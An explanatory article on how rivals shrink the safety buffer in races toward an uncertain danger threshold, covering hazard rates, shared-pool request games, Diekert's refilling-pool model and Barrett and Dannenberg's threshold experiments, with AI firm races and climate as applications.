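# How a rival's pace shrinks the safety buffer in races toward a danger threshold

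## What a safety buffer is and how a rival enters the calculation

In a race toward a danger threshold, several parties each gain by pushing something further, but a disaster strikes all of them if it goes too far. They may be pushing up the catch from a fishery, the carbon dioxide in the air or the capability of AI systems. The danger threshold is the level beyond which the disaster comes, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. Economists have studied the one-party version for half a century. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) traces it to a 1976 paper about eating a cake of unknown size. Models with several parties came later, and since 2013 some have dealt with companies or countries building AI.

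Anyone who knows a danger threshold only roughly has a reason to stop short of the best estimate. The distance between the stopping point and that estimate is the safety buffer. In models with no such estimate, the buffer is how early a party stops or how little risk it accepts. Earth-system scientists left a buffer when they set the safe limit for carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million, deliberately some way below the level at which they suspect abrupt change. *Beyond the 1.5°C planetary boundary* gives the 2025 level as 423 parts per million, so the world is well past the safe limit and may or may not be past the threshold.

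AI companies use the term too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its most advanced models, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without countermeasures could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets alert thresholds that a model is meant to reach before those levels, and it allows the thresholds to be changed if fast progress means the "safety buffer is no longer adequate". The 2024 version, from Google DeepMind, explained that a buffer is needed because tests come in rounds and a model can improve between them. An alert leads to a response plan but not necessarily to a halt, so the buffer gives the company time to prepare. In the theoretical models, by contrast, a party stops when it reaches the buffer.

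### From an unknown threshold to a hazard

Suppose the threshold is at one of 100 levels, all equally likely. The first step up has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting it. After 50 safe steps, only 50 possible levels remain, so the next step has a 1 in 50 chance, and after 90 safe steps the chance is 1 in 10. The risk rises even though the threshold stays fixed, because each safe step rules out one of the levels where it could have been.

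The chance of disaster in the next small step, given that none has happened yet, is the hazard. Reliability engineers use the same quantity for machine parts, and NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, describes it as the rate at which the survivors are "falling over the cliff". To write it down, let f(x) be the probability density of the threshold at level x (roughly, how likely it is to lie right there) and let F(x) be the chance that it lies at x or lower. Then

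hazard(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

Dividing by 1 − F(x) removes the levels already passed safely from the threshold's possible locations. With the 100 equally likely levels, f stays the same while the denominator shrinks, so the hazard rises. If the threshold instead follows an exponential distribution, the hazard is constant, and a party learns nothing about the next step from a long safe run. Liski and Salanié assume that the hazard never falls as the level rises, an assumption also used in most of the models of races.

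Hazards along a path do not simply add up to a probability, because a later step matters only if all the earlier ones were safe. Add them into a running total H, the cumulative hazard, and the chance of having crossed the threshold is

1 − exp(−H).

Ten steps at 10% each give H = 1 and a chance of about 63%, not 100%. (Compounding ten separate steps gives 65%; the formula is exact for a continuous path.) The conversion also works in reverse. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) starts from published estimates of the chance of triggering a climate tipping point by 2100 and solves for the hazard that would produce them.

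When the threshold is a fixed but unknown level, a party risks crossing it only by going further than it has gone before, so stopping removes the risk. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) makes this point about someone drawing down a reserve, who runs no risk of crossing the tipping point and learns nothing about where it is as long as the reserve stays above its historic low. In other models, the hazard depends on the level itself, so the danger continues for as long as a party stays there, and disaster eventually arrives. The two kinds of model can use similar-looking formulas and still lead to opposite conclusions about whether stopping helps.

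Liski and Salanié add a delay between crossing the threshold and suffering the disaster. They compare this to skating on thinning ice, which cracks before it gives way. The Greenland ice sheet may be in that state now. With a delay, the absence of a disaster so far no longer proves that the present level is safe. They define the "legacy" of the past as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet appeared. A delay also reduces the weight on the expected damage from each new step, because the damage comes later. By their formula, a mean delay of ten years and a discount rate of 5% a year reduce that weight to two thirds. A planner who fears that the catastrophe has already been triggered will retreat if that would reduce the damage, but will otherwise become bolder, to collect the gains while they last.

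The simpler assumption is common for AI. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms and assume that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so stopping development ends all further risk while profits continue. This simplifies the mathematics but somewhat favours the firms. If misuse takes months to organise after a capability appears, a few months without incident after a release are weak evidence of safety.

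### Where a party acting alone stops

Suppose a firm acting alone earns a steady profit from what it has already built. One more step would raise that profit by a proportion g but carry a hazard h of losing everything for good. The expected value after the step is (1 + g)(1 − h) times the value before it. For small steps, this multiplier exceeds 1 whenever g is greater than h. The firm's stopping rule is therefore to continue only while the proportional gain from the next step exceeds its hazard.

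The rule depends on how fast profits are still growing relative to their current level, not on the size of the business or the firm's patience. Size drops out because a larger firm has more to gain from each percentage point and correspondingly more to lose. Liski and Salanié have a more general condition, in which a planner weighs the marginal gain from going further against the hazard multiplied by the damage. If the disaster takes everything, the damage is the whole discounted future and the gain is a fraction of that same future, so the discount rate cancels. Fudenberg and Koh work through a standard model of two firms selling the same good, in which a bigger market makes the firms stop sooner because their margins are already high and a further improvement adds proportionally less.

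In a numerical example, each step adds 5% to profit. The hazard is 1% at the first step and rises by one percentage point with each later step.

| Step | Hazard of this step | Chance of having crossed by now | Gain of 5% (alone) | Gain of 8% (with a rival) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | go on | go on |
| 2 | 2% | 3% | go on | go on |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | go on | go on |
| 4 | 4% | 10% | go on | go on |
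| 5 | 5% | 14% | stop here | go on |
| 6 | 6% | 19% | | go on |
| 7 | 7% | 25% | | go on |
| 8 | 8% | 31% | | stop here |
| 9 | 9% | 37% | | |
| 10 | 10% | 43% | | |
| 11 | 11% | 50% | | |

Without a rival, the party stops after step 5, with an accumulated risk of about 14%. The rule is exact only for very small steps, so the fifth step is slightly worse than break-even (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975), but we treat it as a tie and assume the party takes it.

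The table also shows the size of the buffer. The chance of having crossed the threshold reaches one half by step 11, so step 11 is a fair central estimate of where the threshold lies, and stopping at step 5 leaves a buffer of six steps. Even with no rival, this careful, fully rational party accepts a one-in-seven chance of ruin. The rule allows as much risk as the gains justify to the party taking it, and leaves out harm to anyone else unless someone adds it to the calculation.

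### How a rival changes the sum

A lead is the distance between the front-runner and its nearest rival, in capability or in months. A lead is worth money because customers, investors and recruits drift toward whoever is ahead. Suppose this raises the gain from each step by three percentage points, to 8%, while the hazards stay the same. The party now continues to step 8, with an accumulated risk of about 31%. Its buffer has shrunk from six steps to three, although its beliefs about the danger and its dislike of disaster have not changed. If the rivalry had added six points, the party would have continued to step 11 and kept no buffer.

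The three points can be derived from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, in which each firm earns a share of a prize. The prize grows with the firm's own technology at a rate β, and the share depends on the gap between the two firms, with a sensitivity γ. When the firms are level, the proportional gain from moving ahead is β + γ/2. A β of 5% and a γ of 6% give the 8% in the table, with the three points coming from γ/2. If γ is zero, the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, and the rival no longer affects the calculation. The bonus also depends on the firm's position. With the same numbers, a firm 20 steps ahead gets only about 1.4 extra points, because it already has most of the market, while a firm 20 steps behind gets about 4.6.

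A party's best response is the choice that serves it best given what it expects the other to do. If each firm in the example expects the other to stop at step 5, its best response is to continue to step 8, so the plan to stop together at 5 fails. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each party's choice is a best response to the others'. Both firms going to step 8 is an equilibrium because a ninth step would offer 8% against a hazard of 9%, and a firm that stopped earlier would lose market share while its rival continued to increase the danger anyway.

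The two firms finish level at step 8, so neither has the lead that each was racing for. Leaving aside profits earned along the way, each can expect to have 1.02 times its starting value after allowing for the risk. If both had stopped at step 5, that figure would have been 1.10. By continuing, they took more than twice the risk and ended with a lower expected value, even without counting harm to outsiders.

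The example assumes that each firm treats its rival as standing still while it considers its own next step, so it doesn't show that rivals always overshoot. Other outcomes are possible if a firm can see its rival stop and knows that its rival will see it stop too, and the formal two-firm model depends on this.

### Total thresholds and frontier thresholds

How much one party's restraint achieves depends on the type of threshold. A total threshold applies to the sum of everyone's actions. A shared fishery has one, and so does the climate when Liski and Salanié treat it as an unknown budget for cumulative emissions. A frontier threshold applies only to the frontier, which is the capability of the most advanced party. Most models of AI races use this kind. In *Racing to Ruin*, only the leader's technology matters for the disaster, however close behind the other firm is, and *Cooperating against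 Catastrophe* (2026) defines the frontier as the higher of two firms' capabilities. With two parties at levels x₁ and x₂, the chance of having crossed is F(x₁ + x₂) for a total threshold and F(max(x₁, x₂)) for a frontier threshold.

Suppose one party is at 8 and the other at 5, so the total is 13 and the frontier is 8. If the second party had stopped at 3, the total would be 11, but the frontier would still be 8. With a total threshold, one party's restraint always lowers the risk somewhat, as long as the others don't take up all the room it leaves. The shared-pool game examines how they respond. With a frontier threshold, restraint by a party that is behind lowers the risk only if it makes the leader feel less pressed and stop earlier. The follower's own steps add no hazard until it draws level, so it can chase the leader at no extra risk to itself, but the chase puts pressure on the leader.

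A leader's restraint directly lowers a frontier risk, but only for a while if the follower keeps going. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stand still before the follower draws level. After that, the follower sets the frontier, and the risk depends on where the follower stops and how careful it is on the way. This is the weakness of unilateral restraint, in which one party slows or stops while the others remain free to continue. Pacing, a milder policy of advancing no faster than safety knowledge or institutions can keep up with, has the same weakness if only one party adopts it.

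Real AI risks probably depend on a mixture of how advanced the leading system is and how much capability companies have in total. The chance of losing control of an unprecedentedly capable system depends mostly on the leading system. The chance that thieves get hold of a dangerous model is closer to depending on the total, because it grows with the number of companies that have one. An argument for slowing down can therefore be sound for the theft risk but fail for the control risk.

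Two questions remain about these races. First, when does a rival's expected advance reduce the safety buffer to zero, rather than only shrink it or, if the shared danger is great enough, leave it unchanged? Second, when does one party's buffer raise the total risk by giving the lead to someone less careful? The second question arises mainly with frontier thresholds.

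## Sharing a pool whose limit is unknown

For a total threshold, a simple game shows exactly when the buffer falls to zero. Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman ran an early version as an experiment in *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players* (1990), and their later paper *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* (1995) gives the equilibria. A group shares a pool of points. The users know only that its size lies between a and b, with all sizes in that range equally likely. Each user privately requests an amount and receives it if the requests add up to no more than the pool. Otherwise, all users get nothing.

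The size of the pool is the danger threshold, and the midpoint of the range is the best estimate of it. Farmers who share groundwater are in a similar position if pumping too much would ruin the supply for all of them.

### How one user responds to the others

Suppose the others request R in total and one user requests r. If the sum lies between a and b, the chance that the pool is large enough is (b − r − R)/(b − a), so the user can expect to get

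r × (b − r − R)/(b − a).

A larger r means more points if the pool survives but a lower chance that it does. The two effects balance where b − 2r − R = 0, which gives the best response

r = (b − R)/2.

Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2014) derive the same condition in *Time and uncertainty in resource dilemmas*, with α and β in place of a and b.

The user therefore takes half of what the others leave below the top of the range. If it expects them to take one more unit, it takes half a unit less. This makes up for only half of their increase, so the total still rises by half a unit, the margin below the best estimate shrinks by the same amount, and the group moves closer to disaster.

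There is an exception when the others ask for very little. A total of up to a carries no risk, so a user should always take at least enough to bring the total to a. If R is no more than 2a − b, the best response is to take exactly that amount, a − R. A user who expects the others to ask for one more unit then takes a full unit less, and the total stays at a.

### How many users it takes to remove the buffer

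With n identical users, each faces R = (n − 1)r. Putting this into the best response gives r = b/(n + 1), and the total is

nb/(n + 1).

This total exceeds a only if b − a is greater than a/n. Otherwise, the users stop at the safe edge and get a/n each. So the group takes no risk as long as each member's safe share is at least as large as the whole range of uncertainty. Botelho and colleagues find the same condition.

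Suppose a pool holds between 100 and 130 units, with a best estimate of 115. Based on the low figure of 100, the safe share is 33.3 units each for three users, which is enough, but only 25 each for four.

| Users | Each requests | Total | Buffer below 115 | Chance the pool survives | Expected take of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 100% | 100 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 100 | 15 | 100% | 100 |
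| 4 | 26 | 104 | 11 | 87% | 90 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 108.3 | 6.7 | 72% | 78 |
| 6 | 18.6 | 111.4 | 3.6 | 62% | 69 |
| 7 | 16.25 | 113.75 | 1.25 | 54% | 62 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 115.6 | none | 48% | 56 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 123.8 | none | 21% | 26 |

The eighth user removes the buffer. In general, the total reaches the best estimate when

n ≥ (a + b)/(b − a),

which is the best estimate divided by half the width of the range. Here that is 115/15, or about 7.7. A user with the pool to itself always keeps a buffer, because it never asks for more than the larger of a and b/2, and both lie below the midpoint.

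The fourth user makes the difference because each user follows the same stopping rule as a party acting alone, taking the next step only if the proportional gain exceeds the hazard. Just past 100, one more unit carries a hazard of 1/30, or 3.3%. That unit is a gain of 1% for a single user who already has 100 and 3% for one of three users, so they stop. For one of four users the gain is 4%, which is worth the risk. Users of a pool go further because each has less to lose, unlike the two rival firms, which did so because market share was at stake.

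Four users would find it hard to keep a promise to stop at a total of 100, even though each would gain little by breaking it. If three of them ask for 25 each, the fourth does best by asking for 27.5. Its expected share rises from 25 units to 25.2, while the expected share of each of the others falls to 22.9, a combined loss of more than 6 units. A single manager running the pool for the whole group would stop at 100 however many users it had.

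### What one user's restraint achieves

While the total is above the safe edge, the other users take up part of the room left by one user's restraint. If one of n users visibly commits to a smaller request, and the others make their best responses to it and to each other, each unit it gives up lowers the total by 1/n of a unit. For example, if one of four users cuts its request from 26 to 22, the others each raise theirs from 26 to 27, and the total falls from 104 to 103.

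If one user lowers its request to 10, the other three ask for 30 each, and the pool is safe because the total is exactly 100. The group's expected take rises from 90 to 100, but the user who made the pool safe gets 10 units when it could have expected 22.5, while each of the others gets 30. Going below 10 doesn't reduce the total any further, because the others increase their combined requests by the same amount.

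The order in which people ask also matters. The 1995 paper covers users who make requests one after another. If each sees the earlier requests, three users ask for a total of 113.75 instead of stopping at 100. The first asks for 65, the second for 32.5 and the third for 16.25. Seven users who ask at once reach the same total. Early users claim more because they know later users will cut back in response. Four users in sequence ask for a total of about 122 and have no buffer left.

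### More uncertainty can mean less caution

Sharing the pool is risky because users don't know how much it holds. If everyone knew that it held exactly 115, any number of users could share it without risk, since anyone who asked for a little more would lose everything.

Keep four users and a best estimate of 115, and widen the range around it. At plus or minus 10 they stop at the safe edge, now 105. The total goes on falling with the edge until the range is about plus or minus 13, and then it turns upward. At plus or minus 15 they take 104, at 25 they take 112, and at 30 they take 116, past the best estimate. The reason for the turn is that users beyond the safe edge aim at a fixed fraction of b, the most optimistic possible size, and a wider range raises b. (Laboratory groups also tend to ask for more as uncertainty grows.)

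Dislike of risk has the opposite effect and postpones the loss of the buffer, though enough users will still remove it. Aflaki (2010), in *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons*, restates the 1995 solution for users whose satisfaction from an amount z is z to the power c. A user with a c of 1 cares only about the average outcome, and a smaller c means a stronger dislike of risk. The total becomes ncb/(nc + 1), so only the product of n and c matters, and sixteen users with a c of one half take the same total as eight with a c of 1. In the 100-to-130 pool, six users with a c of one half would stop at the safe edge, and the buffer would last until the sixteenth. (The condition for stopping there is b − a ≤ a/(nc); it appears in the working paper without the a.)

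Aflaki also studies ambiguity, where people are unsure of the probabilities themselves. If they dislike ambiguity strongly enough, more of it can lead them to take less. So the effect of not knowing the pool's limit depends partly on whether users think they can put odds on it.

Two users also stop at 100 because going over the limit would destroy everything. If it only reduced everyone's take by about a tenth for each unit of excess, they would go to about 107, because the first unit past 100 would add a small chance of a small loss. In a similar example from Aflaki, users respond to a rival's advance by taking less, even when damage is slow. Aflaki concludes that they take more if damage is slow enough, but that result comes from a mistake in the integral for the expected payoff.

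Another equilibrium is worse than anything in the table. If every user asks for the full 130, nobody gets anything, and no single user can save the pool by asking for less. *Dilemmas, coordination and defection* (Maas, Goemans and colleagues, 2017) presents a related model with two equilibria. Users take too much in both, and in one they are certain to destroy the resource.

### Does the future restore restraint?

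The request game lasts one round, so players have no reason to preserve the pool for later use. Botelho and colleagues extend the game to as many as ten rounds. In their wider-range version, six users share a pool whose size varies randomly each round between 150 and 850 units, and the game ends the first time their total requests exceed the pool.

The prospect of future rounds barely lowers the equilibrium request, which is 117 units per user with ten rounds to go and 121 in the last round. The total of about 702 gives the pool a 21% chance of surviving each round, and each user can expect 31 units over the whole game. If every user asked for 25 units in every round, which is completely safe, each would get 250. The best joint plan would give each user 274.

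Each user has reason to conserve the pool only if it is likely to survive, and each expects the others to wreck it. *The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024) describes the same logic for dangers that nobody controls, where people who might lose a resource whatever they do have reason to use it up sooner. For one user among six, much of the danger is also beyond their control, because it comes from the other five.

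In Botelho and colleagues' game, the size of the pool is redrawn at random each round, so a level above the guaranteed minimum that was safe in one round may not be safe in the next. If the threshold is fixed but unknown, users can agree on the highest level they have already survived.

### A pool that refills until someone takes too much

In *Threatening thresholds?*, Diekert (2017) works out the fixed case. Several identical users share a pool over endless periods, and it refills completely each time as long as their total use has never exceeded the threshold. If they exceed it, they enjoy what they took in that period and then lose the pool forever. Diekert's example is a freshwater reservoir that rain refills each year and that seawater would spoil if the water fell too low. In the working-paper version, Diekert (2015) compares the pool to a magic pie that is whole again tomorrow if nobody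 eats too much today.

The users equally share a total, s, that experience has shown to be safe. Each can also take extra. If the pool survives, the new total becomes the known-safe level, which they share equally from then on.

Users in this game go beyond the level of use known to be safe at most once. If they stay put, they learn nothing and face the same decision tomorrow, so any step worth taking later is worth taking now. They also gain nothing by splitting a step into smaller ones. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and 0.3 is safe. Going straight to 0.5 succeeds with probability 5/7. Stopping at 0.4 on the way gives 6/7 times 5/6, which is also 5/7. The 2015 paper compares this to walking toward a cliff in total darkness, where the walkers cannot tell from the solid ground underfoot how far away the edge is. Taking two steps postpones some of the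 risk, but also the higher consumption. Diekert proves that the delay is not worthwhile, because by assumption the users would rather leave the intermediate level than stay there.

When the level known to be safe is higher, users have less to gain from an increase and more to lose, so they take a smaller step, and above a certain level they take none. Staying put is then an equilibrium, because each user who expects the others to keep to their shares does best by keeping to its own. A single manager would also stay put. In the model, the threat of collapse alone can therefore hold selfish users to the best joint outcome, without a treaty or an enforcer.

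### Where selfish users go too far

Below that level, users take too big a step. Diekert identifies three effects. A user who takes more today gets all of the extra consumption, but everyone shares the added risk of collapse. If the step turns out to be safe, everyone also benefits from knowing it, which gives each user a reason to explore too little. Diekert allows that this last effect could in principle outweigh the other two.

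For a fixed number of identical users, though, the algebra is clearer than that. Let c be what each user consumes after the step, L the chance that the step is safe, L′ the (negative) rate at which that chance changes as the total rises, and δ the discount factor, meaning the weight on next period relative to this one. Write K for δ/(1 − δ). A manager acting for all N users chooses the step so that

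u′(c) + K[N L′u(c) + L u′(c)] = 0,

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c and u′(c) is what a little more adds. Multiplying Diekert's condition for the selfish users by N gives

N u′(c) + K[N L′u(c) + L u′(c)] = 0.

The two conditions differ only in the first term. The risk and the shared benefit carry the same relative weight in both, but the selfish users count today's consumption N times as heavily as the manager does. So they consume more than the manager would, as long as each condition has a single solution.

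Diekert's worked example has ten users, a discount factor of 0.8, a pool of size 1 and a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Satisfaction is the square root of consumption. The closed-form solutions give these results:

| Known-safe level | Best estimate of the threshold | A manager goes to | Chance the pool survives | Ten selfish users go to | Chance the pool survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
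| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 75% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 87% | 0.92 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | stays | 100% | 0.83 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | stays | 100% | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | stays | 100% | 0.67 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | stays | 100% | stays | 100% |

The manager stops exploring once 0.38 is known to be safe, while the ten users stop only once about 0.64 is (the article's text says roughly 0.62). If the users start at 0.5 or below, their step takes them to the best estimate or past it, so they have no buffer. Starting lower also makes them finish higher, because they have less to lose. Users who know that 0.6 is safe aim for 0.67, while those who know only that 0.3 is safe aim for 0.92. So what a group has already secured can matter as much as the number of rivals in it.

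A discount factor of 0.8 represents great impatience, and Diekert chose it to magnify the effect of rivalry. At 0.95, the manager stops exploring at 0.34 and the ten users at 0.43. As the factor approaches 1, K grows without limit, the first term becomes negligible, and both stopping points approach one third. Very patient rivals therefore behave as a single manager would, however many there are.

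Even where staying is an equilibrium, there is always another in which every user claims as much as it can. If the others each claim everything that remains, the pool will be lost whatever one user does, so that user should claim what it can too. Which outcome occurs depends on what users expect each other to do. In the example with ten users, Diekert finds that caution is the better choice over a wide range of known-safe levels, even for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that all the others will claim everything. The calculation assumes, though, that everyone agrees about the odds and the payoffs.

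Users may still grab what they can when they know the threshold. If ten users know that the limit is 0.2, for example, each would rather take everything the others leave and let the pool collapse, although a manager would keep to that limit forever. In this example, users can hold to a known limit only if it is at least about 0.29, because the safe level must be worth enough to each of them, whereas a manager would conserve the pool at any limit above 0.04.

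### When users approach the limit gradually

Diekert acknowledges that few real resources show one jump in use followed by permanent restraint. One reason is that boats, pumps and factories take time to build, so users often have to increase their use in smaller steps. This makes the group more cautious overall. By Diekert's rule, the ten users who start at 0.4 would jump to 0.83. If they could add only 0.1 per period, they would reach 0.6, have more to lose by then, and stop at 0.67. The pool's chance of surviving the whole increase would double from 28% to 56%. Diekert warns that this works only if the users trust each other. A user who doubts the others and sees the scope for grabbing grow each year has good reason to grab first.

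Small steps also make sense when the damage depends on the size of the overshoot. In a version where users can still live off what is left after a collapse, a single manager approaches the limit in several steps to avoid overshooting by much. Two rivals take one large step unless they are extraordinarily patient, with a discount factor of about 0.998 or higher. So rivalry can make the approach too fast as well as too long.

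Users in Diekert's game still explore in a single step rather than gradually when there is a delay between crossing the threshold and seeing the collapse, a case that Liski and Salanié examine for a single planner. The size of the step will generally change, since later damage counts for less. The threat of collapse also restrains users less when the pool does not refill, as with a mine whose shafts would cave in if too many people dug at once. The threat can limit extraction for a while, but as the stock runs down, users return to the same wasteful path they would have followed without it.

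### Why the two games give different answers

In both the request game and Diekert's game, more users usually means a thinner buffer, and each group has a safe level it can keep to if every share is valuable enough. If the requests in the request game add up to too much, users get nothing, not even the part that would have been safe. But users in Diekert's game keep what they took in the period of the collapse and lose only what they could have taken later, so their patience matters.

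They also differ in who keeps the gains from boldness. In the request game, a user keeps all of its extra request if the pool survives. In Diekert's game, it has the extra to itself for one period, and then everyone shares the larger safe total equally. That is why patience can make rivalry harmless there. If a bold user could keep its larger share in later periods, it would have a lasting reason to move first, and even very patient rivals could go too far. Fishing quotas based on past catches reward early expansion in this way, as do markets where customers stay with the firm that reached them first.

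## Laboratory tests with people and with language models

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) extends the reasoning about a pool of known size to countries that must cut emissions. Economists usually describe their problem as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does best by making no cuts, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all made them. A known catastrophic threshold can turn this into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do its share as long as the others do theirs. If the others' cuts fall just short of what is needed, the last country can prevent the disaster by doing its share, which costs much less than the disaster would.

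If nobody knows where the threshold is, no country's share is decisive. Each extra cut lowers the chance of disaster slightly, and the country that makes it receives only a fraction of the benefit. Barrett concludes that countries then face the prisoners' dilemma again, except in special cases where the range of possible thresholds is narrow and has a sharp upper end. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be matters much less, because countries can still aim to stay below a known threshold and weigh the average damage.

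Barrett illustrates the argument with an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six players had €40 each and had to pay in €120 between them, or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Five of the ten groups failed. Barrett blames the rules, which did not let players communicate, and works out what a treaty would have done. If all six agree to pay €20 and one drops out, the other five do best by cutting their payments to a total of €84. The sixth player can then pay the missing €36 or accept a 90% chance of losing their €40. Either way they end up with €4 on average, when they could have kept €20 by staying in. That loss is enough to deter dropping out without any other penalty, but only because everyone knows that the threshold is €120.

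### Ten players with twenty chips each

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. The experimenters gave each player €11, with which they could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, so it was worth €0.50 to the group but only €0.05 to its buyer, and no player would buy one for that return alone.

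The threshold gave them another reason, because in the basic version each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. The ten players could buy only 100 cheap chips between them, so they also needed 50 expensive ones. Before buying, each player made a non-binding proposal for the group's total and a non-binding pledge of how many chips they would buy, and the whole group saw both.

Each chip stands for a unit of restraint, so the danger threshold is the minimum number of chips needed, and the safety buffer is any chips beyond the best estimate of that number. Ten groups played each of four versions. When the loss or the threshold was uncertain, every value in the range was equally likely, and a spinning wheel picked one after the players had bought their chips.

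| Version | Loss per player | Chips needed | Mean proposal | Mean total bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | €15 | 150 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Uncertain impact | €10 to €20 | 150 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain threshold | €15 | 100 to 200 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The two groups that failed when the threshold was certain each did so because one person bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of safety. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all four lost the wheel spin.

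With the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, the best joint plan was to buy 200 chips, a buffer of 50 beyond the best estimate of 150. The players proposed a buffer of about 16, then bought only roughly half of the best estimate. Some said afterwards that they had made their proposals to encourage the others and had thought a target below 200 was more believable. When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer. Most players disliked risk, but this had no detectable effect on what they did.

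### Where cooperation breaks down

Barrett's theory also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Let w be the width of the range of possible thresholds. Within the range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w, which saves its buyer €15/w on average. The buyer also gets the usual €0.05 back, so an expensive chip is worth its €1 price only if 15/w is at least 0.95. In general, players can coordinate on full safety only if

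w ≤ X/(c − b),

where X is each player's loss in a disaster, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is what each chip pays to every player. Here the dividing line is at 15.8 chips. If the range is 10 chips wide, an expensive chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer. At 20 it is worth €0.80, and at 100 only €0.20, although the group as a whole still gains €2.

The number of players does not appear in this formula because each player in the chip game stands to lose €15 regardless of how many others are playing. In a shared pool, each new user reduces what the others stand to lose, so the safe-edge condition includes the number of users.

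Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with five ranges, all centred on 150. They took the narrowest and the widest from the earlier experiment and ran three new ranges, again with ten groups each.

| Possible thresholds | Best joint total | Mean proposal | Total pledged | Total bought | Players who kept their pledge | Result |
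|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 groups safe |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 158 | 151 | 154 | 80% | 4 safe, 6 with a 30% to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 161 | 151 | 117 | 55% | none safe |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 163 | 154 | 113 | 46% | none safe |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 18% | none safe, 1 with a 7% chance |

Cooperation broke down between a range width of 10 and a width of 20, as predicted. This happened even though the wider range made the chips easier to divide. Groups with the 140-to-160 range could have reached safety with 16 chips each, while those with the 145-to-155 range had to agree on who would buy an extra one. Pledges did not predict the difference either, since both sets of groups promised about 151 chips in total, but those with the narrower range bought 154 and those with the wider range bought 117.

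The theory is less accurate about the amounts. It predicts that selfish players beyond the line will buy nothing, but players there did buy some. The experiment also doesn't show that a little uncertainty is harmless. Half as many groups reached complete safety with the 145-to-155 range as with a known threshold. That difference could be chance, but ten groups per version are too few to rule out a real effect.

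Earlier experiments with shared resources, which Barrett and Dannenberg review, mostly used groups of five who could not communicate. Players asked for noticeably more only when the range of possible pool sizes became much wider. Researchers usually attributed this to misjudgement, such as believing that a more uncertain pool is also bigger. Misjudgement alone would not explain why cooperation in the chip game broke down so close to the line.

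Players still show more restraint with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. For *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg had ten more groups play without any threshold. These groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 under the uncertain threshold and 151 under the known one. Selfish players would have bought none with no threshold or an uncertain one. The uncertain threshold increased purchases by more than half, but mostly of cheap chips. Only a quarter of the players facing it bought any expensive chips, and 2 out of 100 bought all ten of them.

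### Unknown odds and late warnings

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) also reports on players who, unlike the students in Magdeburg, did not know the odds. The game was like Milinski's, with six players who each had €40 and could pay in €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Players could propose a group total before the first and sixth rounds.

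In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was €120. In two others it lay between €0 and €240, with equal odds for every value in one and higher odds near the middle in the other. In the last two, even the experimenters didn't know the odds. For one, each participant secretly added a ball to a known set before the draw. For the other, one person alone in another room arranged 50 balls in any pattern, without knowing what they were for.

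All ten groups paid in at least €120 when they knew that was the threshold. When they knew only the odds of each possible threshold, two groups in ten reached €120 in each version, and when the odds were hidden too, one group did in the first version and none in the second. €120 is a slightly strict standard for the version where all values were equally likely, because the best joint total there was €100. The effect of ambiguity is less certain than that of not knowing the threshold, but it goes against Aflaki's prediction that people who strongly dislike ambiguity may become more careful.

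The best joint total was an equilibrium in both versions with known odds, because the possible thresholds were €20 apart and a player who held back could drop the group's total below one of them. Most groups still fell short of it. Self-interest does not fully explain this failure, and the players' reactions to each other may explain some of the rest. One group with hidden odds paid in €6 in the first round and €26 by the end. Another started with €14 and reached €118. In the closing questionnaire, 31% of all players said they had cut their payments after seeing others pay little, while 6% said they had raised theirs after seeing others pay a lot.

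This is the opposite of the best response in the request game, where a user takes less if it expects the others to take more. A selfish player in Dannenberg and colleagues' game also has, if anything, more reason to pay when others pay little, since any money it keeps will probably be lost. People who cut back anyway make a rival's lack of restraint more damaging than the theory of selfish players implies. The correlation between early and late payments is weaker evidence that people cut back in response to others than the questionnaire is, because some groups may have contained more generous people.

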